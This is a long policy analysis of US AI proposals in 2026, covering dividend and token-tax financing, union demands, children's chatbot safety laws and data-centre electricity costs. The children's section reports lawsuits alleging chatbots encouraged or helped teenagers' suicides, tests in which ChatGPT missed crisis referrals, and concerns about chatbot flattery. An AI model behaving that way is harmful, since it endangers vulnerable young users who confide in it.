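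The electricity tax alone could not pay for all this. Data centres used about 4% of American electricity when Kelly published his plan, or roughly 170 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $1.7 billion. Raising $100 billion would require a rate of nearly 60 cents, several times what industrial customers usually pay for the power itself. If data centres doubled their consumption, the rate would still be about 30 cents. Most of Warren's money would have to come from her broader taxes on wealth and profits.

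### Bores's dividend and what it would pay

Alex Bores would pay the AI dividend only after evidence of harm. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he lists three conditions that could start the payments: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling or squeezed wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. He wants these triggers to operate without "political discretion", but gives no figures for them. The figures matter because an ageing population also lowers the share of people in work, and output often recovers faster than employment after an ordinary recession. The conditions could also miss people already in trouble, because losses confined to young programmers and customer service staff would hardly move a national average.

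Bores would raise money through a token tax and through warrants in the big AI companies, which give the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price well above today's. If a share costs $100 now and the warrant sets a price of $300, the government gains $200 when the share reaches $500 and nothing if it never passes $300. Warrants are much gentler than Sanders's plan to take half of each company. Bores would also reduce tax breaks for AI investment that leads to less work. The revenue would go to direct payments, training and education, and public oversight of AI.

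If all of this raised $100 billion a year and every dollar went to payments, each of about 265 million adults would receive $377 a year, or $31 a month. That would be welcome, but nobody could live on it. A typical full-time worker earns roughly $60,000 a year, so payments that replaced wages would need far more revenue.

| Yearly payment | Recipients | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $377 | All 265 million adults | $100 billion |
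| $12,000 | All 265 million adults | $3.2 trillion |
| $60,000 | All 265 million adults | $15.9 trillion |
| $60,000 | The 10 million displaced workers Kelly worried about | $600 billion |
| $60,000 | 34 million people, or 20% of the labour force | $2 trillion |
| $60,000 in wages | One million people in public jobs | $60 billion |

Paying every adult a typical wage would cost about half of US GDP, or around three times federal revenue. For comparison, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year. A 10% token tax would need $1 trillion in taxable sales to raise even the $100 billion in the first row.

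Bores argues that the money would grow with the need for it, because if AI did most of the work, AI companies would earn vastly more and the warrants could become very valuable. That is plausible over the long run, but the government would also lose income and payroll taxes from everyone who had stopped earning. Share prices could also fall in the same recession that triggered the payments.

The dividend works better for sharing a windfall than as insurance against job loss, because equal payments would give a surgeon with a secure job as much as a dismissed paralegal. Split equally among all adults, the $60 billion that would employ a million people would come to $226 each. A universal payment is simpler, and nobody has to prove why they lost their job, but a party that mainly wants to protect displaced workers would get more for its money from unemployment insurance.

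### Would a tax slow adoption?

Casar hopes a token tax would delay layoffs a little, giving people time to adapt. But the tax falls on every use of AI, whether it replaces a clerk or helps a nurse finish paperwork. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased their employment by 10% over two years. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, but if even part of that growth came from AI, the tax would prevent some jobs from being created as well as save others. Khanna would tax only the AI that displaces labour, which is fairer in theory but requires officials to judge when AI has displaced workers, the same judgement that made New York's checkbox fail.

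A low tax probably wouldn't slow adoption much, since a company that expects to save a salary will accept slightly more expensive tokens. A high tax would slow it, and would also push companies to run free open-weight models on their own machines, where there are no token sales to tax. Casar's tax on computing power might cover some of that use. Congress can't get both a large, dependable income and a big reduction in AI use from the same tax, so a party should choose one of these goals in its plank.

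The strength of the objection about China depends partly on how the tax is designed. Casar says he has no interest in "a race to the bottom", but that does not answer the objection. A tax on sales to American customers by any provider would at least avoid favouring Chinese models in the American market. Warren's electricity tax would be harder to adjust in this way, because a company could move its data centre abroad and serve the same customers.

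Warren, Casar, Khanna and Bores all argue that the tax code already favours machines over people. Khanna cites an estimate by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that companies pay about zero tax on digital tools, while employer and employee together pay around 30% when a company hires someone. They are right that payroll tax applies to workers and not to software. Their argument about the quick write-off of equipment is weaker, because companies can also deduct wages immediately. Lower payroll taxes on entry-level workers would address the problem directly without requiring anyone to measure AI, but Congress would have to replace the lost revenue.

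### What the unions want, and how business replies

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, union leaders spoke more about how employers use AI than about dividends. According to Axios, they attacked "bossware" (software that monitors workers), discriminatory algorithms, digital copies of people and the harvesting of workers' data. Jamie Brown, the president of National Nurses United, said that billionaires had an interest in "de-skilling and replacing us". In a resolution, the delegates told politicians that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, but not both.

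Unions have had more success in the states. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the layoff notice law, one of four bills on AI at work that Gavin Newsom signed. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the bills would help keep people in control of the technology and limit surveillance. She had told Axios earlier that Khanna's jobs plan was "way more developed" than Newsom's executive order. In New York, unions spent August pressing the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

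Khanna wants every large company to bargain with its workers over new roles, profit sharing and shorter working weeks, and he would keep human drivers in self-driving trucks. Bargaining is sensible because the changes differ between workplaces, but most American workers have no union, so Khanna would have to let them elect representatives. Requiring human drivers is harder to justify once self-driving trucks are reliably safer, because customers would be paying for drivers who had little to do.

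Many business leaders reply that politicians are treating a sales pitch as fact. Fairlie and Wu record that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks companies are using AI as an excuse for job cuts they wanted anyway. All three profit when companies buy more AI, but the employment data are closer to their view than to Amodei's. *Democrats pivot on AI*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, describes Kelly's fund as redistribution paid for by taxes on large companies.

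Employers' advisers are more open to rules on how managers use AI. Goldfarb wants a human to make the final decision on any firing and record the reason, workers to get plain notice when AI played a part, and companies that pay for independent bias audits to get credit for them. He also wants one national standard. Most unions could accept these proposals, apart from the credit for audits, and they would protect people whether AI takes many jobs or few.

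## Children: age checks, chatbot design and liability

Members of Congress have found it much easier to agree on protecting children from AI than on taxing or testing it. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require chatbots to tell users that they are not human and pornography sites to check ages, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Bipartisan pairs of senators have also introduced bills. One, from the Utah Republican John Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff, covers chatbot safety, privacy and parents' role, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would stop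 chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

Each party can support this plank on its own principles, Republicans as a defence of parents' authority and Democrats as consumer protection. The law already has separate rules for children on alcohol and contracts, so a politician can support a rule for minors without accepting that the government should regulate AI in general.

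The agreement weakens when a bill would make companies responsible for how they design their products. The House left the "duty of care" out of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), although a version with that duty passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024. A Senate committee advanced four proposals in August 2026, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Both packages lapse if Congress does not finish them by early January, and the new Democratic majorities would then have to start again.

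### Four different harms

Most of the new bills are about companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts in his last days, according to a statement included in *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* by Encode, a youth campaign group. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

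Sexual images made with AI are a separate problem, because the victim may never have used AI. A classmate can use an app to make a fake nude from her photograph, and an age check on chatbots would not protect her. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The Take It Down Act now requires American platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Bores and Warner plans both add measures against AI-made child abuse images.

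Children also tell chatbots things they would not tell a teacher, and companies can keep what they say. The main federal law on children's data protects only those under 13. According to Sen. Edward Markey's office, the Senate has unanimously passed his update, COPPA 2.0, which would extend protection to teenagers and strictly limit what companies collect.

The fourth worry is that pupils will let AI do their thinking. This affects far more children than the other three, but the harm to each child is usually much smaller, and a good teacher can often repair it.

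### How strong is the evidence on chatbots?

The deaths show that something can go terribly wrong, but the lawsuits over them give only one side's account. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be largely accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give harmful answers later in the same conversation.

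Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, cites OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of its users show signs of mania, psychosis or other mental health emergencies each week. The estimate covers all ages and doesn't measure how many of these people became ill because of the chatbot. Many young people say chatbots help them. McBain and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those found it helpful. This doesn't prove that the advice was good, but a party that wants to stop young people from using chatbots this way should consider where they would go instead.

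In the most detailed recent test, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or eating disorders, or to take part in sexual role-play. But it failed to refer the teenager to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent.

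OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It also said its larger data set showed ChatGPT displaying more helpline information to under-18s during the same period. The first reply may explain the result, but a parent who sets up the controls because a child is in immediate danger would want to know about the delay. The second does not contradict the test, because ChatGPT could show the helpline more often and still miss many teenagers who need it. It would be good for an independent evaluator with access to OpenAI's records to test these features, because Common Sense has campaigned for stricter laws and OpenAI has a product to defend.

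### Six ways to protect a child

| Instrument | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Josh Hawley's bill, which Blackburn put in her draft, would make chatbot companies verify ages | Telling a 15-year-old from an 18-year-old |
| Parental access and controls | Bores would let parents see a child's exchanges with AI | A parent who pays attention and is safe to tell |
| Duty of care | Blackburn would require reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm | Courts deciding what is reasonable |
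| Bans for minors | New York's legislature voted to bar companion chatbots for under-18s | A good definition of "companion", and age assurance |
| Product liability | A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin would let users sue over AI as they would over a faulty product | A family able to sue after the harm |
| School limits | Mallory McMorrow would ban mobile phones in classrooms | Teachers enforcing the rule |

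A politician can combine several of these, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill does. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* lists the other senators' bills that her draft absorbs. One is Hawley's, which would ban companion chatbots for children and impose criminal penalties on companies that let chatbots hold sexually explicit conversations with them. Blackburn's office says platforms would also have to take reasonable care with features that keep under-17s online for longer, and could not do market research on children under 13.

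California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is milder. A company must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including a referral to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People injured by a violation can sue. Because the duties towards minors depend on the company knowing the user's age, companies have some reason to avoid finding it out.

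Governor Newsom signed that law but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* says the vetoed bill's supporters, led by Common Sense, filed a ballot measure with much of the same language a week later. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, voting unanimously to ban companion chatbots for children, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

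The hard part of a ban is defining "companion". Teenagers confide in ChatGPT even though it is a general assistant, and a ban on products sold as companions would not have covered it when Adam Raine used it. A ban on any chatbot that can hold a friendly conversation would also prevent children from using homework tools. McQue found technology companies trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Some of these exemptions may be sensible, but a party should ask whether each one is based on how children use the product or only on how the company markets it.

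Product liability avoids this problem because a court looks at what a particular product did. In Garcia's case, a federal judge let her claims about the app's design go ahead in May 2025 and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. In an article that Tech Policy Press (2026) summarised in August, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute says she thinks courts are starting to treat chatbots and social media feeds as products. The threat of a large award could make developers more careful with every user, including children who lie about their age, but a lawsuit comes only after somebody has been hurt and has found a lawyer.

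### What happened when Australia set an age limit

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep children off, and neither children nor parents face penalties. The law covers platforms including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube but no chatbots, so its main use for AI policy is as a test of how well age checks work.

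By March the platforms had deactivated about five million accounts, according to The Next Web's *Australia says Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, and YouTube are not complying*. Children's behaviour changed much less. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the national online safety regulator eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, along with their parents, just before or around the time the law took effect and again about three months later.

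| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with at least one restricted account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth of the children who would have had accounts no longer did, but children overall reported using social media as often as before. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly either. The survey has no comparison group of children not covered by the law, so something else could explain part of these changes. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy is working.

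Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, while only about 7% mentioned using a VPN, a tool that can hide which country a user is in. So the early failure was mostly that companies didn't check ages, not that teenagers got around the checks. That is encouraging for supporters, because a regulator can fine a company. But children had little need to evade such weak checks, and more of them may learn how when the checks improve.

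An earlier survey by the regulator asked 898 parents, who reported a larger fall in account-holding, from just under half of children to 31.3%. Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, still considers this progress remarkably modest. Some of the gap between the surveys arises because the parents' children were aged 8 to 15, but some parents probably also didn't know about their children's accounts. Parents who think a ban is working may also stop asking questions, and children who have broken a rule may be slower to admit that something bad happened online.

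Britain's government announced its own under-16 ban in June 2026, before these results came out. Shout Out UK, which teaches political and media literacy, argued in *Our Response to the Government’s Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) that protecting young people also requires education and action against technology companies.

### A child who asks for help about abuse

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot late one evening that her stepfather hits her, and asks what would happen if she told a teacher.

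Under a rule like Bores's, her parents could see the conversation. This could be the quickest way to get her help if her mother reads it first, but it could put her in serious danger if her stepfather does. She may also never ask for help if she knows they can look. A system that sends only alerts, without the conversation, is safer in most families, but an alert that she is in distress could still go to the man who is hitting her. A plank on parental access therefore needs an exception for abuse, and should perhaps let a teenager name another adult to receive alerts.

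Under a ban, a companion chatbot would have to turn her away. She might then ring a helpline or talk to a friend, which could be better than talking to a machine, or she might give up. She could also claim to be 18, and the chatbot might then give her advice meant for an adult, such as to move out. If she was using a general assistant, a ban on companion chatbots might not apply.

She would fare best under a duty of care if the company took it seriously. Children will foreseeably tell a chatbot about abuse, so a careful designer would have the chatbot answer her question, give her a helpline number, encourage her to tell the teacher, and send nothing to her parents. It should not promise her that the teacher will keep the secret, because American teachers generally have to report suspected abuse. But a company that mainly fears lawsuits might make its chatbot recite the helpline number and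 end the conversation. Blackburn's draft would also give parents tools such as access to a minor's privacy settings, and an abusive parent could use them.

Congress could reduce these risks by having a regulator work with people who run helplines to write guidance on abuse, and by protecting companies that follow it. Even then, the outcome would depend on whether the model recognised what she was saying, and the Common Sense test suggests that models still miss many such moments.

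### Privacy and free speech

To find out which users are children, a service has to learn something about its adult users too. If it asks for documents, everyone has to hand them over, and somebody has to store them, at least briefly. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had reached a contractor's system and might have seen identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to settle disputes about their age. A service can instead guess ages from behaviour, as OpenAI does, but this means studying what people write, and it can be slow. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime.

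The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, published *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The paper proposes that parents mark a phone or computer as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for this mark and block the child. This answers the privacy objection well because nobody would have to show a passport, but it would miss children whose parents never turn the setting on and those who borrow a friend's phone. California has passed a similar but compulsory measure, which will require operating systems from 2027 to ask for a user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to apps.

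Ambrose also opposes bans for all minors and prefers to give parents better controls. She praises, with reservations, a bill by Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. OpenAI publicly takes a different view. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) says that responsibility should not fall primarily on parents or young people, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. This is close to the argument for a duty of care, though endorsing the principle is easier than endorsing a law that lets families sue.

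American courts will limit what a party can promise. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because children have free-speech rights. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages, because states may keep sexual material from minors even if that means adults must prove their age. A conversation with a chatbot can be about almost anything, so a rule limited to sexual content should be much easier to defend than one that keeps teenagers off chatbots altogether.

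Opponents of a duty of care fear that companies would protect themselves by blocking lawful discussion of subjects such as sexuality or self-harm. Supporters can reply that the duty should apply to design. Congress could require a company to turn off features that press a child to keep talking, without telling it which subjects to avoid. This distinction between design and content works well for notifications and rewards, but less well for a chatbot's flattery, because restricting flattery means restricting what the chatbot says.

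### Phones and AI at school

Besides the phone ban, McMorrow wants to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. California already bans AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. Such a rule costs little, is easy to understand and is hard to oppose.

The evidence for phone bans is mixed. A 2025 study by Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils at schools with strict phone rules did not have better mental wellbeing. They used their phones less at school but not significantly less overall. Figlio and Özek found that test scores in a large Florida district improved in the second year of a ban, after suspensions rose in the first. A ban may help pupils concentrate, but it is unlikely to solve a mental health problem that continues at home.

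It would not stop pupils using AI for homework either. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse in an exam without it than those who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. Schools should therefore care about which kind of chatbot pupils use. Common Sense found that teenagers could leave ChatGPT's Study Mode by choosing "Show me the answer", even during study hours their parents had set. OpenAI told Fried it had allowed this deliberately after consulting teenagers and education experts. The Turkish results suggest that parents and schools should at least be able to lock Study Mode on.

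### What young people ask for

Young people's groups mostly want companies to change their products and are less united about age limits. In Canada, *Gen(Z)AI* (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, 2026) brought together 100 randomly selected people aged 17 to 23 in four regional forums. Each recommendation needed the support of at least 90% of participants. They asked for less flattery from chatbots, user control over how conversational a chatbot is, and an independent regulator that can audit AI systems.

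The forum on age assurance warned that age checks threaten privacy and could push children towards unmoderated platforms, but still recommended them for generative AI, using anonymous digital tokens. In such a system, a trusted body would check someone's age once and issue a token that proves only that they are old enough, so the chatbot company would never see a name or a passport. The participants also wanted time limits on storing age data, and safety audits of the companies that collect it. However, most of them were already adults, so an age limit would affect them little.

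Teenagers who sit on advisory councils have similar priorities. ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy* calls for better design, digital education and privacy protection rather than restrictions alone, and for young people to have a say in the decisions. In July 2026, members of Colorado's youth advisory council took their own proposals on AI and social media to state legislators (Toomer, 2026, *Colorado students want stronger state regulations of AI, social media*).

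Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, describes an American group that published its demands in October. The group's four main goals are to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own AI laws, protect people against digital fakes, and promote designs that help and protect users. An age limit is not among them. The demand about state laws would put the group at odds with the White House, and its concern about catastrophe goes well beyond what most politicians propose when they talk about protecting children.

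## Energy: who pays for data centres, and whether to stop building them

Households that never use a chatbot may still help pay for data centres through their electricity bills. Nearly every American AI plan, including the White House's, promises to prevent this. The plans differ over whether it is enough to make data centres cover their own energy costs, or whether the country should stop building them for a while.

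### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

The most obvious cost is connecting a data centre to the grid. A large data centre often needs new substations and transmission lines, and utilities usually spread the cost over all their customers, as WNYC's *Gov. Hochul Wants Tech Companies to Pay For Data Center Power Costs* explains.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on such an upgrade and divides the cost among one million households over 20 years. Each household pays $25 a year before interest, or about $47 if the utility borrows at 7%. If the data centre pays for the upgrade, households pay nothing. Many real cases fall in between, because regulators often divide the cost of shared lines according to how much power each group of customers uses when demand peaks. If the data centre accounted for 40% of that use and households for the rest, each household would pay $15 a year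 before interest.

The data centre also has to stay open. If it agreed to pay the full $25 million a year but closed after five years, the households could owe $25 a year each for the remaining fifteen. Ohio has a special tariff that puts more of this risk on data centres, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that most states have not yet given data centres their own rate class.

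The second cost is harder to see because it comes through the price of electricity, which a data centre can raise for other customers even if it covers all its own costs. For example, a region's customers might buy 100 units of electricity at $10 each. If a new data centre needs ten more, the grid has to use more expensive power stations, and the price might rise to $12. The data centre would pay $120 for its electricity, but the other customers' total bill would rise from $1,000 to $1,200.

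In Texas this second cost may be the larger one. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all 371 data centre projects announced in the state were running by 2030. In its main case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or $16.40 a month for a family using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About $11 of that would come from higher wholesale prices and $5 from transmission charges. So even if the data centres paid for every new transmission line, the family would still pay about $11 more a month.

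The model is not a forecast, and developers will probably never build some of those projects. But with only a quarter of the announced demand, Zhou and colleagues still found more than half the wholesale effect.

### Have bills gone up?

New demand can also lower bills. Much of what a household pays for electricity covers power stations, poles and wires that cost about the same however much electricity people use. A big new customer shares those fixed costs. If its demand lasts, utilities also build new plants, which may be cheaper to run than the old ones.

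This seems to have happened recently. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the average American household's electricity rate by about 6%. Two of them work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from power companies. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, so simply comparing states with many data centres and states with few could be misleading. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the miles of motorway that the federal government had planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which mostly follow those roads, but the 1947 plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices after adjusting for population and economic output.

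The method is clever but somewhat fragile, because the road plan predicts only moderately well where data centres went. A statistical test designed for that problem still rejects the idea that data centres raised prices. Other studies of the same years also found no large rise. *AI for AI* (2026) cites work by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group that found real prices fell in the states where demand grew most. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, mentions a Georgia Tech paper that found a small rise in rates after a county's first data centre arrived.

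The newer evidence from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, is much worse for households. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available, normally three years ahead. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Some of those data centres do not exist yet, since PJM buys for the demand it expects. In the first seven months of 2026 this added $10.48 to the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour, about 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A family using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its utility passed on the full amount.

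Timing explains most of the conflict. The EPRI study stops in 2024, and the first of PJM's very expensive auctions did not affect bills until June 2025. Data centres helped pay for the grid while it had spare capacity, but they now need power faster than utilities can supply it. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) found a lag in grid construction three years after a county's first data centres arrived. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

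A candidate who says data centres have already raised everybody's bills therefore goes too far. The claim is well supported in PJM's states, and it will probably become true in more places if building continues at this pace. A company that cites the 6% figure as a prediction for 2028 goes too far in the other direction.

### Water, jobs and taxes

Some data centres use millions of gallons of water a day, according to ACEEE, an energy efficiency group. Others use very little because they cool their machines with fans and sealed pipes instead of evaporating water, though this usually takes more electricity. A limit on water can therefore raise power use, and the right choice may differ between Arizona and Ohio. Local officials often can't tell whether a company has kept the promises about water use in its permit application. Water utilities and environmental groups told the Federation of American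 Scientists, for *Before Breaking Ground*, that there are no standard reports on individual sites' water use to check against those promises.

Data centres create some local jobs, but fewer than many of their supporters claim. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* summarises a Brookings Institution report that found that some sites give steady work to local contractors, while others provide mainly temporary construction jobs. Even temporary work is valuable to an electrician, which is why the building trades dislike moratoriums.

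The best argument for hosting a data centre is usually the property tax it brings in. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, they supply 38% of the county's general fund, and the county has lowered homeowners' tax rate every year for a decade. These figures come from an investor's newsletter, Tusk Ventures' *A Smarter Deal for the Data Center Boom*. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that tax breaks for data centres almost always cost state and local taxpayers a lot of revenue, even where property tax receipts rise. Both claims can be true, because a county may collect property tax on a building while the state gives up sales tax on the computers inside it. Indiana's tax breaks can last 50 years, which makes them hard to withdraw if the expected jobs don't appear.

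### What each plan would do about the $500 million upgrade

| Plan | Who pays for the upgrade | What it does about the price of power | Can the data centre go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | The data centre | Blocks rate rises for residents | Yes, and faster if it uses renewable power |
| Warner | Whoever the regulators choose | Rewards efficient buildings | Yes |
| Markey | The data centre | Makes the company fund clean power and storage | Only with a federal certificate |
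| Blackburn | Depends on a ratepayer agreement | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| Khanna | Nobody, during a pause | Prevents new demand in three states | Not in Pennsylvania, Michigan or Wisconsin |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Nobody, during a moratorium | Prevents new demand nationwide | Not until Congress passes new laws |

Bores gives developers a good reason to cooperate, since a year's delay can cost them more than a substation would. The promise to block rate rises is harder to keep. If the wholesale price goes up, a utility that can't charge residents more has to recover the money from shops and factories or absorb the loss. State commissions also set most household rates, so Congress would have to take over some of their work or persuade them to act.

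Senator Warner's disclosure rules would give the public better information, and federal agencies could fine companies that failed to report or gave false figures. But his office says a new data centre would not have to submit its estimates until 180 days before it starts operating. By then the company will have built most of it, and the town will have voted on the permit long before. The tax break for green buildings would reduce waste, but an efficient data centre full of AI chips still uses a huge amount of power.

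Markey's draft does the most about both kinds of cost. A company that funds enough new supply to meet its own needs raises everyone else's prices much less, provided the supply is ready in time. In the Texas model, letting developers put gas plants beside data centres cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Solar, wind and batteries were also options in the model, but the results included a lot of gas because gas plants run at any hour. Markey's draft, however, would accept only clean power, which may cost more or take longer in return for lower emissions.

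Blackburn's ratepayer agreements resemble a pledge that seven large technology companies signed at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's present rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. Bowring wants data centres to bring their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. In a separate auction, they would bid against one another for scarce power and no longer drive up the price of the capacity households need. A party that wants to keep the costs of data centres off other people's bills should probably start with this proposal, although it has attracted far less attention than moratoriums.

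Politicians from both parties already support the general idea. Heatmap lists bills from Chris Van Hollen and from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the biggest companies pay for their own power plants and grid upgrades, and at least seven states are working on similar laws. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, has a similar plan. For the industry, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argues in E&E News' *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers* that states should not treat data centres differently from other large industrial customers. This is fair in principle, since a new steel mill also raises the price of power and nobody asks its owner to compensate the neighbours, but steel mills are not being built by the hundred as data centres are.

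States may also lack the power to charge data centres more. The campaign group Food & Water Watch says that federal law gives states no discretion to do so, and that federal regulators have overturned higher rates for cryptocurrency mining. It uses this to argue against building data centres at all. But Congress could change the law, so a national party can offer a remedy that a governor may not be able to.

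### Moratoriums

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium in March 2026, and she introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. It would stop data centres from being built or expanded until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its gains with workers, and protect utility bills, communities and the environment. Congress would also have to ensure that any new data centre had the community's approval and received no government subsidy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

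Some of these conditions are easy to check, but the one on bills is not. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the sponsors as saying that new data centres "must not increase" consumers' bills. The Texas model suggests that almost any large data centre would fail this test, while the EPRI study suggests that many would have passed it a few years ago. An opponent of data centres could therefore prolong the ban for years by choosing a model like the Texas one.

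Short bans with a definite task are easier to defend. In July, Kathy Hochul of New York became the first governor to impose a statewide moratorium, which covers the largest data centres and lasts a year. She used an executive order instead of signing the legislature's bill, which her staff said raised more complicated questions, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had courted data centres, told regulators to hold up projects until they had made sure the projects would not raise Texans' bills, Fortune (2026) reports. Soon afterwards, the industry group Build American AI named Texas as a model for other states, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

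A pause gives regulators time to write new tariffs and utilities time to build. But if a utility has already ordered equipment for data centres that never open, its remaining customers may have to pay for it. Rahm Emanuel raised a related objection, telling Axios that what matters is whether politicians use the time to plan for the country's energy needs.

Khanna told Axios that he chose Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin for his pause because companies had forced data centres on communities there. A pause would protect those communities from noise and construction. But Pennsylvania buys its power in the same PJM auctions as Virginia and Ohio, so if the data centres went to those states instead, Pennsylvanians would still pay higher capacity charges and would lose the tax revenue. Bowring's separate auction would protect them better.

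### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Bores told Colvin that data centres are where AI first meets democracy. Sanders wants to use opposition to data centres to slow AI itself, and his office says the moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The AI Now Institute also treats data centre policy as a way to influence AI policy as a whole.

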